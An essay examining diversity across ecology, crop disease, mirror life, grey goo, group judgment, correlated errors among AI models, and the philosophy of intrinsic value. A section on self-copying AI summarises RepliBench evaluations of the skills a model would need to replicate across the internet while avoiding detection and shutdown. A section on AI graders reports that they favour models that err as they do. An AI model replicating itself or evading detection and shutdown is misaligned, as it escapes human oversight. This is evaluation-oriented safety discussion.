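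One pattern in the surveys fits this explanation. Among threatened species, whose populations have often lost diversity for reasons unrelated to parasites, more diversity went with less parasitism (a correlation of −0.54). This evidence is suggestive at best, because Gibson and Nguyen added conservation status to their analysis after registering their plan, and the pattern weakened when they used a looser definition of "threatened".

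More surprisingly, uneven crop mixtures reduced disease more than even ones did. Crop experimenters usually know which disease they are studying, and the best defence against a known disease is a field made up mostly of plants that resist it. Many of the uneven mixtures may have been fields of this kind, as in the rice experiment. An even mixture should still be safest against an unknown specialist.

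### Specialists and generalists

If the threshold argument is correct, genetic diversity should protect hosts more against specialist parasites than against generalists. Gibson and Nguyen found that a parasite's host range had no effect on how well diversity protected hosts. Paplauskas (2026) disagrees in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*. He combined their data on animals and bacteria with data from an earlier meta-analysis, for a total of 211 comparisons from 48 studies. Diversity significantly reduced the success of parasites that infect only one species. The estimates for parasites with several host species also showed reductions, but these were not significant.

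The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, which gives the theory some support but isn't decisive. Host range is the number of species a parasite can infect, whereas the theory is about which genetic types it can infect within a species. A parasite confined to one species might still infect every member of it. Paplauskas used host range because researchers have measured specificity within a species in very few parasites, and he says that assuming host range reflects it substantially moderates his conclusion.

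He also tested whether diversity makes outbreaks more predictable. When a single strain attacks uniform populations, some should be almost wholly susceptible and others almost wholly resistant, as in the example where a uniform population usually escaped but occasionally lost nearly everything. Mixed populations should have more similar outcomes. With single-host parasites that had little genetic diversity, outcomes varied less among mixed populations than among uniform ones, while with genetically diverse parasites they varied more. Neither result was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. But 88 of the 89 comparisons with low parasite diversity came from laboratories, while most of those with high parasite diversity came from the field, so the setting may explain the difference.

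Variety among hosts can also help a pathogen that infects several species. In Britain, grey squirrels carry squirrelpox with little harm, but the virus kills red squirrels that catch it from them. A virus this deadly might run out of hosts if there were only red squirrels, but the grey squirrels keep it circulating.

### The invasion paradox

A plant that spreads into a new region is also a replicator, but it competes with the residents instead of infecting them. Elton argued that communities with many species resist such newcomers, but his evidence was fairly weak. *The invasion paradox*, by Fridley, Stachowicz and colleagues, describes separate lines of later evidence for and against his claim. Small plots with more native species tend to have fewer invaders, as Elton expected, but large regions with more native species often have more foreign species too.

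The usual resolution is that different causes dominate at the two scales. Soil and climate vary little within a small plot, and each extra resident uses some of the light, water and nitrogen that a newcomer would need. Across a large region, conditions vary widely, and warm, fertile valleys with many habitats suit both native and foreign plants better than cold, barren ones do.

Invented numbers show how both can be true at once. Suppose that a plot in a harsh valley has room for 8 species and a plot in a mild valley has room for 20, and that invaders take whatever room the natives leave:

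| | Native species | Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh valley, plot 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Harsh valley, plot 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Mild valley, plot 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Mild valley, plot 2 | 14 | 6 |

Within each valley, plots with more native species have fewer invaders. But the mild valley averages 13 natives and 7 invaders per plot, and the harsh one averages 5 and 3, so someone who compared only the averages would conclude that natives attract invaders. If they then removed natives from the mild valley, invaders would take their place.

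Elton's claim therefore holds when a place loses species and everything else stays the same, but it doesn't predict which places have the most invaders. Even where it holds, diversity reduces a newcomer's success without necessarily bringing its reproduction number below 1. The reduction depends on which resources the residents use. Twenty shallow-rooted grasses may leave plenty of deep water for a shrub, and one deep-rooted resident could then do more to keep the shrub out than all the grasses together. As at Cedar Creek, plots with more species are more likely to include such a plant by chance.

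### Threats that exploit what everything shares

Corn with Texas cytoplasm was vulnerable because the plants shared one trait, and the remedy was to grow corn without that trait. This remedy would not work against a replicator that exploited a trait common to all living things. Mirror bacteria are the clearest proposed example.

Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of nucleotide. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that such a bacterium could infect an unusually broad range of hosts. It could evade many of the immune defences of humans, other animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules partly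 by their handedness. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail against it for the same reason.

If they are right, the variety among living things would give little protection. An oak and a human differ greatly, but both evolved their defences against organisms of the same handedness as themselves. Adamala and colleagues also argue that mirror life could not arise from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Natural selection has therefore had no chance to favour a defence against it. Past threats shaped the variety that exists today, and a designed replicator need not resemble any of them.

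It is unclear how likely this is. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say they cannot rule out the worst case, but they do not predict it. A mirror organism would have disadvantages, and its host range might be narrower than they fear. They think making one is probably at least a decade away, and two of them, writing later in Think Global Health, put it at 10 to 30 years. Most of the group began as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The group recommends that nobody make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe.

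An older debate about self-copying machines raised a similar worry. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), trace it to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Eric Drexler made it famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he warned that tiny machines able to build copies of themselves from ordinary matter might outcompete bacteria and consume the living world. This scenario became known as "grey goo". Such machines would use organisms as raw material, and organisms of every species are made largely of the same few elements.

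In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) asked what would limit tiny self-replicating machines that consume living things. The limits he listed include how fast the machines could spread, the energy and chemical elements they would need, the heat they would give off, and the resistance of ecosystems. He put most weight on people's readiness to stop them. Freitas assumed that rearranging a kilogram of matter would take about 100 megajoules. If all living things have a dry mass of about 10¹⁵ kilograms, consuming them would take 10²³ joules, roughly the energy Earth absorbs from sunlight in ten days. Machines that tried to do this within a day would release heat far faster than the planet normally does, so people would at least notice. Slower machines would be harder to detect but would leave more time to respond.

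Yudkowsky (2000), in a mailing-list reply, endorsed Hal Finney's objection that Freitas had matched advanced defenders against primitive attackers. The defending machines would check every cell on the planet, while the attacking ones would be less efficient than a green plant. Finney expected that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone built such a defence. This is a strong objection to relying on a shield, though it doesn't show that the attackers are feasible. Freitas and Merkle later maintained that effective countermeasures should be possible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. A worldwide shield of identical machines would also be dangerous, since a shared flaw could turn them into the threat they were built to stop.

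### Self-copying AI

Researchers have measured only parts of the problem for AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, 20 tests of skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

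The UK AI Security Institute thought it unlikely that those models could replicate under real-world conditions. The tests are simplified versions of real tasks, and the models did better at the early stages than at the later ones. A real attempt would also require completing several steps in a row without being noticed. If it needed five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, it would succeed about 8% of the time. A model that could retry would do better, unless its failures got it detected. The Institute explains that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to. The Institute had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. These findings describe the models of 2025, and newer ones may be considerably more capable.

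None of this gives a reproduction number, which would depend on how many working copies each copy made before people found it and shut it down. Differences between computer systems could reduce that number for a program that relies on a single flaw, as resistant plants did for rice blast. They would do less against a program that could work out a new approach for each system, because it would be a generalist even if each of its methods were specialised.

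### Speed and shared weakness

How fast a replicator changes also determines how long variety can hold it back. The earlier pathogen, with a reproduction number of 0.75 in a mixed population, causes an average of 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 infections each time it arrives, including the first, and then dies out. Suppose a mutant that can infect a second type of host has a reproduction number of 1.5, so it can spread. If one infection in 100,000 produces this mutant, the original pathogen would have to arrive about 25,000 times on average to produce one. At a rate of one in 40, it would have to arrive about ten times.

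So in a mixed population a specialist gets few chances to change, but the right change benefits it greatly. This protects well against a pathogen that mutates slowly and at random, but much less well against a replicator that someone redesigns after each failure, or one that is an agent and can plan its own growth. The outcome also depends on how quickly defenders respond. Corn growers could replace their seed before the blight ruined many harvests, whereas Finney worried that the defence against grey goo would come too late.

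More variety helps only if it includes differences in the trait that the replicator exploits. When R is 3, adding a hundred new kinds of host does nothing if the pathogen can infect all of them, but the pathogen cannot spread if more than two thirds of the population resist it, even if the resistant hosts are all alike. To protect itself from an unknown replicator, a society should identify what its members have in common and keep some alternatives in reserve, as the seed producers did with ordinary cytoplasm. If no alternative exists, as may be true for mirror bacteria, the society must either prevent anyone from making the replicator or suppress it directly, as animal bodies do with cancer.

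## Do groups with varied minds and methods make fewer mistakes?

Varied hosts slow a disease because a pathogen that infects one may not infect the next. Varied judges can catch mistakes in a similar way, since an argument that fools one may not fool another. The benefit is easy to calculate for a majority vote, the simplest way to combine judgments.

### Majority voting

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven judges, the figure is about 92%. This illustrates the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If independent judges are each right more than half the time, larger juries are more reliable, and their accuracy approaches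 100% as they grow. If the judges are each right less than half the time, larger juries are less reliable. When three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

If the judges' errors coincide exactly, adding more judges leaves the group's accuracy at 70%. Partial overlap also limits accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses judges whose errors depend on both a shared factor and a private one. If the two factors matter equally, its formula implies that even an unlimited number of 70% judges would reach only about 77%, which is less than three independent judges would achieve.

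A group can do even better than it would if its members' errors were independent. If each of three judges errs on a different 30% of cases, no case gets two wrong votes, so the majority is always right. But if exactly two judges err on every case where any of them errs, the majority is wrong on 45% of cases. The majority of three judges who are each 70% accurate can therefore be right on anywhere from 55% to 100% of cases, depending only on how their errors overlap. Differences in background or training help only if they lead the judges to err on different cases.

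### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Shared errors are easier to measure in AI than in people because researchers can ask hundreds of language models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

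The random baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out. If the three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the people who get a question wrong, two of those people would choose the same answer 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), even if they had nothing else in common. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore come from the questions.

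Their finding about accuracy is more worrying. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so high raw agreement means little. The corrected measure is

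similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues' similarity score is 0 for independent models. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions seemed to explain little of the rise. They used only multiple-choice tests, so the trend may differ for longer work.

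Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models, without giving the graders an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

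Correlated errors also weaken panels of models. The variance formula from the grassland example gives the number of independent votes that n judges are worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

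Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between four and six independent votes on similar questions. That comparison favors people, because Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct, so the human majority could never be wrong. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar gap in forecasting, where answers can be checked against what happened. On 568 questions, the errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

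A panel of models often does no better than its best member. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used the same three collections of language puzzles as Kohli. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions.

| Source and task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
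| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, MNLI | 32 | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, SNLI | 32 | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, AlphaNLI | 32 | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

A vote could still be sensible, because nobody can tell which model is best without some trusted answers. In the legal test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not pick out the right answer because the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

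### Are different developers' models different minds?

The evidence suggests that choosing models from different companies does little to make their judgments more independent. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than models from different families, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference by family. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer made models' errors more similar, but only by about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on the other.

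Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right 98% of the time, but these models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, and their majority was right only 93.3% of the time. Among the six leading models the researchers tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

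The errors of leading models were almost uncorrelated with those of small open models (0.07). Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But extra independence can fail to make up for weaker judges. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, fewer than the three leading models alone, though it did better on a harder set about safety, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

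Different language models are more varied than copies of one model, but much less varied than one would expect from the number of models. In the estimation study, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models.

Taking a vote among many answers from one model removes only its random errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of answers grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. If the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong. If its wrong answers vary instead, the right answer can still win with 40% of the vote.

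How models err may predict the benefit of combining them better than which company made them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested teams in which one model checked others' work. Using a checker from another company did not reduce shared errors. The team whose errors were least like those of the judge it replaced had the largest gain, 10 points, and the team whose errors were most like the judge's had the smallest, 3 points. The paper tested only six teams, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

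### Similar ideas

When a task has more than one good answer, the worry is that models will all suggest the same one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

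For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The measure would rate two metaphors for time as similar even if one compared it to a river and the other to a thief. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

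Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas dominate. In their test, 80% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. But people have long compared time to a river too, and *Artificial Hivemind* includes no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues mention one comparison, by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks are much more alike than people's. Models probably offer a narrower range of ideas than people, but nobody has established how much narrower.

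A simple change to the prompt can recover some of the variety. Asking for the metaphor in the voice of a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that fitted a single category, but it did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

### Diversity and ability

A group with a narrow range of ideas is worse at searching for an answer. Hong and Page (2004) modelled this kind of search in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and concluded that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers. This result is usually called "diversity trumps ability".

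In their model, each possible answer has a value on which everyone agrees. Each member has a method that starts from one answer and arrives at another. The members take turns improving the current answer until none of them can improve it further. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Nobody's method ever makes an answer worse.
- Nobody can reach the best answer from every starting point.
- For every answer except the best, somebody can improve it.
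- One method is better on average than all the others.

A small invented example satisfies all four. Ana, Ben and Chloe start from answers worth 40, 60, 80 or 100, and the table shows the value of the answer each reaches alone.

| Starting value | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 95 | 75 | 85 |

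Ana is the best individual, but she gets stuck at 80, and so would a hundred people who think exactly as she does. Ben and Chloe are both weaker, yet together they always reach 100, because Chloe can get from 40 or 60 to 80 and Ben can get from 80 to 100. The theorem compares two large teams drawn from an even larger pool, one made up of the top scorers and the other chosen at random. If the pool is large enough, the top scorers all use Ana's method, while the random team almost certainly includes all three methods.

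Diversity here means varied methods. The University of Michigan's announcement of the result, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, says that diversity did not necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience. In *Making the Difference*, Page says the benefit comes from combining tools, not from the averaging that steadies an investment portfolio. Two people with the same five tools can try 10 pairs of tools, while two people with ten different tools between them can try 45.

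In her 2014 article *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called these arguments "fundamentally flawed". She found that the theorem fails if two answers can have the same value, because the members may then switch back and forth between those answers forever. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she considered the repaired version trivial. It amounts to the claim that people who can jointly improve every answer will beat copies of someone who gets stuck. She also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefit of randomness, not of diversity.

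Thompson also objected to how people used the result. The College Fix, a conservative news site about universities, quotes her view that the result gave "a scientific veneer" to the diversity field, and reports that UCLA cited Page's work in support of a new graduation requirement. Page had written in 2007 that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. That may be true of the theorem, but a real hiring committee may not meet its assumptions.

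The criticism of the mathematics is right, but a simple theorem can still correct a common mistake, such as filling a team with the top scorers on a single test. The point about randomness seems wrong, because random selection helps only when it brings in different methods, as it usually does. A random draw that happened to produce ten copies of one agent would do no better than that agent alone.

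A more serious weakness is that the simulated agents searched among answers with random values, so success in one part of the problem hardly predicted success elsewhere. This leaves almost no room for expertise, whereas in real life an engineer who has built many bridges will probably be good at building the next one. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that they can't reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability. Although the theorem is a good reason not to hire ten copies of Ana, it gives little reason to replace ten different experts with ten people chosen at random.

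### Settling too early

Groups can also fail by agreeing before they have enough evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, researchers choose between two treatments without knowing which is better. Each researcher uses the treatment that currently looks more promising, sees how many patients recover, and learns the results of the colleagues they are in contact with. Communities in which everyone saw every result agreed faster but more often agreed on the worse treatment.

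A simplified example shows why. Suppose an old treatment is known to cure 50% of patients and a new one actually cures 60%. Three laboratories each try the new one on ten patients and abandon it if fewer than half recover. If they pool their results, there is about a 10% chance that fewer than 15 of the 30 patients recover and all three laboratories abandon it. If each looks only at its own results, the chance that all three abandon it is about 0.5%. If all three stop, nobody collects the evidence that would show the mistake, but a laboratory that continues can collect more evidence and later persuade the others.

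Zollman's historical example is the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find such bacteria, and researchers largely dropped the idea until the 1980s.

The same isolation also lets bad ideas persist. If the new treatment really cures only 40% of patients, laboratories that pool their results continue with it about 18% of the time. When they work separately, at least one continues about 75% of the time, and its patients get the worse treatment. Zollman's title therefore refers to transient diversity, disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends. He found that either limited communication or stubborn initial beliefs could sustain such disagreement, but the two together kept researchers divided for too long.

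Later work narrowed the result. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and treatments that are nearly equally good. On easier problems, well-connected communities are about as reliable and reach agreement sooner. Frey and Šešelja changed several of the model's simplifying assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on which assumptions they chose. The model shows that sharing everything can be harmful, but we can't use it to work out how much a particular field should share.

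### What variety costs

Besides taking longer to agree, people with different methods may not understand each other, whereas Hong and Page assume that members can hand over a half-finished answer without trouble. Suppose Chloe's attempts to pass her work to Ben fail half the time. The pair then averages 90 when it starts from 40 or 60, and still reaches 100 when it starts from 80 or 100. Their overall average is 95, the same as Ana's when she works alone. If more than half of the attempts fail, Ana does better than the pair.

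Research on human teams also finds costs. *Unraveling the effects of cultural diversity in teams* (Stahl et al., 2010) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that culturally diverse teams had more conflict over their tasks and were less cohesive, but were also more creative and more satisfied. *The Data on Diversity* (Nelson, 2014) similarly concludes that teams whose members differ in meaningful ways have more potential for innovation, but need a trusting and supportive culture to realize it. Cultural differences are at best a rough indicator of differences in method, so neither work directly tests Hong and Page's claim.

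A team can reduce these problems by separating the search for ideas from the final decision. Members can work alone at first, which keeps their errors more independent, and compare results afterwards. They then need a common standard for choosing among the results, such as the number of patients who recover.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill extended the case for variety from facts to ways of life. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people should be free to try "different experiments of living", as long as they do not injure others, because practice can show what each way of life is worth. If everyone has to live alike, nobody can discover that another way would be better.

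The other arguments for variety rely on a standard that everyone accepts, but people who disagree about values often disagree about the standard itself. Juries vote on questions with a right answer, Hong and Page's problem solvers agree on the value of each answer, and Zollman's researchers all want to cure patients. If Ben ranked the answers in the opposite order from Chloe, each would undo the other's work.

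Mill's partial answer in *Utilitarianism* was that we can find out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) argues that Mill's own life contained such a test. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in quantity. At twenty Mill fell into a depression that the theory could neither explain nor cure, and he found relief in poetry. He still believed that happiness is what matters, but he changed his view of what it consists of.

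Experience can count against a value system that includes predictions about experience. Someone who pursues wealth because they expect it to make them content can discover that they were wrong. Many disagreements are probably of this kind, and variety helps to resolve them because people can see how other lives turn out. But somebody still has to be willing to learn, and those with the power to act on a better view may never reflect on it.

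Experience is much weaker evidence against values that make no such predictions. A person who puts honour above happiness can accept that honour has made them miserable and still see no reason to change. Asking people who have tried both lives doesn't always help, because living in a new way can change their standards for judging. A merchant who becomes a monk and a monk who becomes a merchant may each come to think their old life shallow. If we counted converts in each direction, we would learn which life is more attractive to the people who try it, but not which is better.

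## Is diversity good for its own sake?

Mixed grasses, mixed crops and mixed teams are useful because they lead to steadier harvests, smaller epidemics and better answers. Philosophers call this instrumental value. Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, regardless of its effects. If diversity has only instrumental value, people who could get the same harvests, health and answers from a monoculture would lose nothing by switching to one. But the Convention on Biological Diversity, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, opens by affirming the intrinsic value of biological diversity.

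People can also treasure a thing for its own sake when its value is not intrinsic. Baum and Owe borrow an example from the philosophers Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen. One of Napoleon's hats sold for $1.4 million because of its connection with Napoleon, not its usefulness. An identical hat without that connection would lack that value. People who love the variety of Earth's species may similarly love it because of its connection with their home. A good test of intrinsic value therefore has to remove such connections as well as practical effects.

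### Two angels, or an angel and a stone

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that an angel is better than a stone, but that it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* quotes his reason, that "two natures are better than one only". In his view, the perfection of the universe depends more on the number of natures than on the number of individuals with the same nature. He argued elsewhere that creatures resemble God more closely if they can do good to one another, which requires some to be superior to others. This treats variety as a means of representing God, so it isn't quite an argument that variety has intrinsic value. But someone with no interest in theology can still ask whether it would be better to add a second angel or a stone.

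Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, developed a related idea into a theory of population, on which adding people to a small population is worth more than adding them to a large one, even apart from the effects on people who already exist. Sider (1991) explains in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* that Hurka appealed to endangered species, whose last few members we go to great lengths to save simply because there are so few. If the same is true of people, each further person adds less value than the one before.

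Hurka's theory is a compromise between valuing a world by its total welfare and valuing it by its average welfare. If total welfare is what matters, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a billion people with excellent lives. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. If average welfare is what matters, Adam and Eve, with a welfare of 100 each, would make the world worse by creating a hundred people with a welfare of 99 each. Hurka's theory is close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones.

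Sider offers a formula that does this. List the members of a population from best-off to worst-off, count the first in full, and divide each later one by a further factor of r, which is slightly above 1:

V = u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

Here uᵢ is the welfare of member i. Lives with negative welfare go into a separate sum. Sider applies the formula to whole populations, but applying it to each species separately gives a simple theory of the value of diversity. If r is 1.01 and every creature has a welfare of 1, a thousand creatures of one species are worth 101, while a hundred creatures from each of ten species are worth 637 in total.

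Aquinas's preference for the stone requires a much steeper decline. If an angel alone is worth 10 and a stone is worth 1, an angel and a stone are worth 11 and two angels are worth 10 + 10/r. The stone is the better addition only if r is more than 10. The formula also leaves out disparity. Baum and Owe think it better to save a rodent species and a frog species than a rodent species and a marsupial species, because rodents and marsupials are both mammals, but the formula gives both pairs the same value.

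Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, objected that Hurka's compromise is no improvement. It implies that adding a happy person can make the world worse by lowering the average, even if she is a hermit who never affects anyone. Whether it was right to create her could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. Sider's formula avoids this problem, because an extra person with positive welfare always raises the total. But Sider doesn't endorse the formula, partly because the relative importance of two hermits would still depend on the Egyptians.

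Anyone who values diversity has to accept that the value of a thing depends partly on what exists elsewhere. If another galaxy contained frogs exactly like ours, the extinction of our frogs would not remove any kind of animal from the universe. Most people would still want to save our frogs, which suggests that they care about the frogs themselves as well as the variety.

### A capsule, a box and a genie

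Baum and Owe ask whether diversity of every sort has intrinsic value, and they use three thought experiments to set other considerations aside.

Baum and Owe use a thought experiment to set aside diversity's effects. The universe is about to vanish, and humanity can save the contents of one space capsule, which will never affect anyone. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. But these would be the last relics of human civilisation, so they might be valuable because of their connection to it, as Napoleon's hat is valuable because of its connection to him. Baum and Owe therefore replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, imaginary objects that can exist only inside the capsule and about which we know nothing except that they differ. They still prefer one of each, and would hope for that even if a random process made the selection, so the value doesn't seem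 to come from the act of choosing.

They are confident in concluding that diversity has intrinsic value in at least some cases. They would also prefer variety among three animals or three people, as long as it didn't affect anyone's quality of life.

With imaginary objects, however, a person might choose variety out of caution. If we know nothing about blarghs, they may be worthless, and taking one of each object avoids the risk of filling the capsule with three worthless things. Cups and shoes don't raise this problem, but they are connected with humanity. A better test would use imaginary objects and stipulate that each is equally good by itself. Many people would probably still prefer one of each, though perhaps not strongly.

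Baum and Owe find it harder to judge a capsule with bad contents. Suppose it has to carry three people in such agony that their lives are not worth living. Baum and Owe tentatively think it would be better if all three had the same type of pain than if each had a different type. If so, a diversity of bad things may be intrinsically bad.

A capsule with three objects can't show whether large amounts of diversity are good, so Baum and Owe next imagine a box that maximises the diversity of whatever anyone puts into it. Using the box takes no effort and changes nothing else, including the practical effects of diversity. Baum and Owe lean towards the intuition that if diversity is good, more of it is better. The competing intuition is that a system can be too disjointed, as a painting can be too messy. They suspect people dislike extreme variety because it does practical harm in real life, and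 because nobody can picture such a complicated system well enough to judge it. The comparison with painting also seems to be about beauty more than moral value.

The box's results depend on how it measures diversity. If someone put all of humanity into it, the box might give everyone a shared language and each person a different second language. The second languages could all be unrelated or form one rich family, or some could have many speakers and others few. Giving each person a different second language creates the most variety and balance, but the overall pattern is monotonous. Baum and Owe would give up some variety for a more complex pattern. With room for 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 kinds, some more common than others, over 100 kinds with one member each. They stress that this is a rough intuition.

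Holding everything else equal is also hard when the contents are people. A box that changed everyone's language, tastes and convictions would change who they are, and that alone might lead someone to refuse to use it.

Unlike the capsule and the box, the last thought experiment involves a trade-off between diversity and something else. A genie will arrange the entire cosmos in whatever way is morally best, without misunderstanding the wish. Suppose that wellbeing has intrinsic value and that one small arrangement of matter produces more of it than any other. To maximise wellbeing, the genie would repeat that arrangement everywhere, leaving very little diversity. Baum and Owe disagree about what to request. One would maximise wellbeing (or whatever else has intrinsic value) and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would sacrifice a little wellbeing for diversity.

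If diversity only breaks ties, it will almost never affect a choice, because exact ties between real options are rare. A uniform cosmos that scored 100 for wellbeing would beat a highly varied one that scored 99.999. Baum and Owe agree that diversity has low importance compared with other intrinsic values, though they are more certain that it has some value.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, gives it much more weight. He asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He would hope for life instead of bare rock, for something like reefs and rainforests instead of only microbes, and for beings who make art and tell jokes. He would also hope that these beings have different values and ideas. He thinks such plurality has immense value, though he admits he has only described it vividly and not argued for it. The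 planet example isolates diversity less well than the capsule does, because most of its steps add life or intelligence along with variety. Only the last step, from uniform to varied opinions, keeps most other things the same.

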